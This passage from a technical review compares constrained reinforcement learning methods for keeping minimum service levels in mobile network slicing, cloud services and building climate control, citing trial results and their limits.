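|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSlicing | 34.3% | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0% |
| RCPO | 42.8% | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 12.7% |
| Fixed penalty | 47.1% | 0.71 ± 0.16 | 12.4% |

SafeSlicing's average is exactly at the limit, so it leaves no margin. Liu, Choi and Han consider the 5% variation tolerable, but a stricter contract might not allow it.

The entry for RCPO could mislead readers looking for a test of CPO, because the paper cites the original CPO paper for RCPO but describes a Lagrangian method. Neither OnSlicing nor SafeSlicing tested CPO or PCPO on physical equipment.

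OnSlicing and SafeSlicing both use a Lagrange multiplier to keep average service above the minimum and a second mechanism for immediate protection, much as CLARA combined a barrier with a safety layer in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) explains that the second mechanism is needed because Lagrangian methods guarantee a constraint only in expectation, and only once training has converged. OnSlicing's fallback protects the agreed level of service, but SafeSlicing's constraint network protects capacity, so nothing prevents slow responses while its agent is still learning.

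### Later work on mobile networks

In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) object that OnSlicing's fallback is too slow for real-time use because it relies on a grid search. An operator could avoid this delay by running the search in advance and storing the best allocation for each level of traffic.

Their own method is closer to projection. It predicts the delay under each possible allocation and picks the one nearest to the agent's proposal that should meet the limit. It reduced violations by up to 93% compared with the other methods, but only in simulation. The method did worse under the stricter of the two delay limits tested, 5 milliseconds, which was only slightly larger than the typical prediction error of about 4.4 milliseconds.

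Few learning systems of this kind have run on real radio equipment. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) list 12 slicing systems, including their own, in *Near-Real-Time Resource Slicing for QoS Optimization in 5G O-RAN*, and five of these ran over the air. Their agent learned on a 5G network with ten smartphones. It minimized a weighted sum of shortfalls in speed, delay and reliability, and cut this sum by 67% compared with existing methods. However, fixed weights do not enforce a minimum for each user, so the sum can be low even if one user is always below the minimum.

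Al-Chaab, Younis and Pompili (2026), in *SlicePlanner*, check each change before and after making it. Their controller predicts how each new setting would affect every slice and rejects any setting that, by a cautious estimate, would miss a service minimum. It applies the best remaining setting, waits 10 seconds, and restores the old one if the struggling user's service has not improved or another slice's has worsened. A bad change can still affect users for about 10 seconds.

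In over-the-air tests with two 5G devices, SlicePlanner had the lowest packet loss of the methods compared. Its main results, up to 86% fewer delay violations than a fixed allocation and 50% fewer than reinforcement learning, come from a simulation. In that simulation, removing the check that follows each change raised the violation rate from 5.2% to 8.9% for the broadband slice and from 6.8% to 11.2% for the low-latency slice.

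On similar equipment, *X-RIC* (2026) set a minimum speed of 12 megabits per second for one slice and a maximum delay of 10 milliseconds for another. One version of its controller delivered 17 megabits per second and a delay of 5 milliseconds. This margin protects users from sudden congestion, but it may also use more capacity than the agreements require.

### Floors in computing and buildings

Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, tested a contractual minimum for coverage in a service that maps movement around a city. Each client sets a range for the share of areas to include, the share of data to use and the time between updates. The program blocks actions that would fall outside these ranges and clamps the result as a second check. In 62,976 decisions on three virtual machines, there were no coverage violations and 21 violations of the limit on update times. A fixed setting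 in the middle of each range had no violations of either kind, so keeping coverage above the minimum can't be credited to the learned policies, though they earned more reward on average.

The count includes only requests that the system admitted. In the overload test, each method received 180 requests, but only about 80 were in service long enough for the controller to make a decision. Every admitted request got the minimum service, but more than half of all requests were still waiting or had only just started. An operator who wants the minimum to apply to every request must also count those in the queue.

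In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learned controller heat an occupied house for a month. Its reward included a fixed penalty for each degree of deviation from the occupants' preferred temperature. Like a fixed bonus per request, this penalty did not hold service at the chosen level. The house averaged 18.3 °C, below the occupants' preferred average of 19.5 °C, and they reported discomfort three times. The controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting, but only 8.0% less after adjusting for the lower indoor temperature. More than half of the saving therefore probably came from providing less heat, although these estimates are uncertain. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the low temperatures in cold weather to how the reward weighed energy savings against comfort.

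Fallback rules have also worked outside telecoms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes experiments from 2022 in which an agent ran the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The agent could take an action only if the predicted sensor reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, stayed within the limit. When no action met this test, the building's existing rules controlled the cooling instead. Projection may need the same backup. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns that one projection layer for electricity networks gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

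No published trial from 2025 or 2026 in telecoms, transport, energy or customer service appears to use policy-level projection to enforce a minimum. One obstacle may be the amount of data each update needs. At one decision every 15 minutes, one network would take about 260 days to collect the 25,000 steps that PCPO used for each update on the Bottleneck task. Even the reduced batches of 500 steps would take about five days each.
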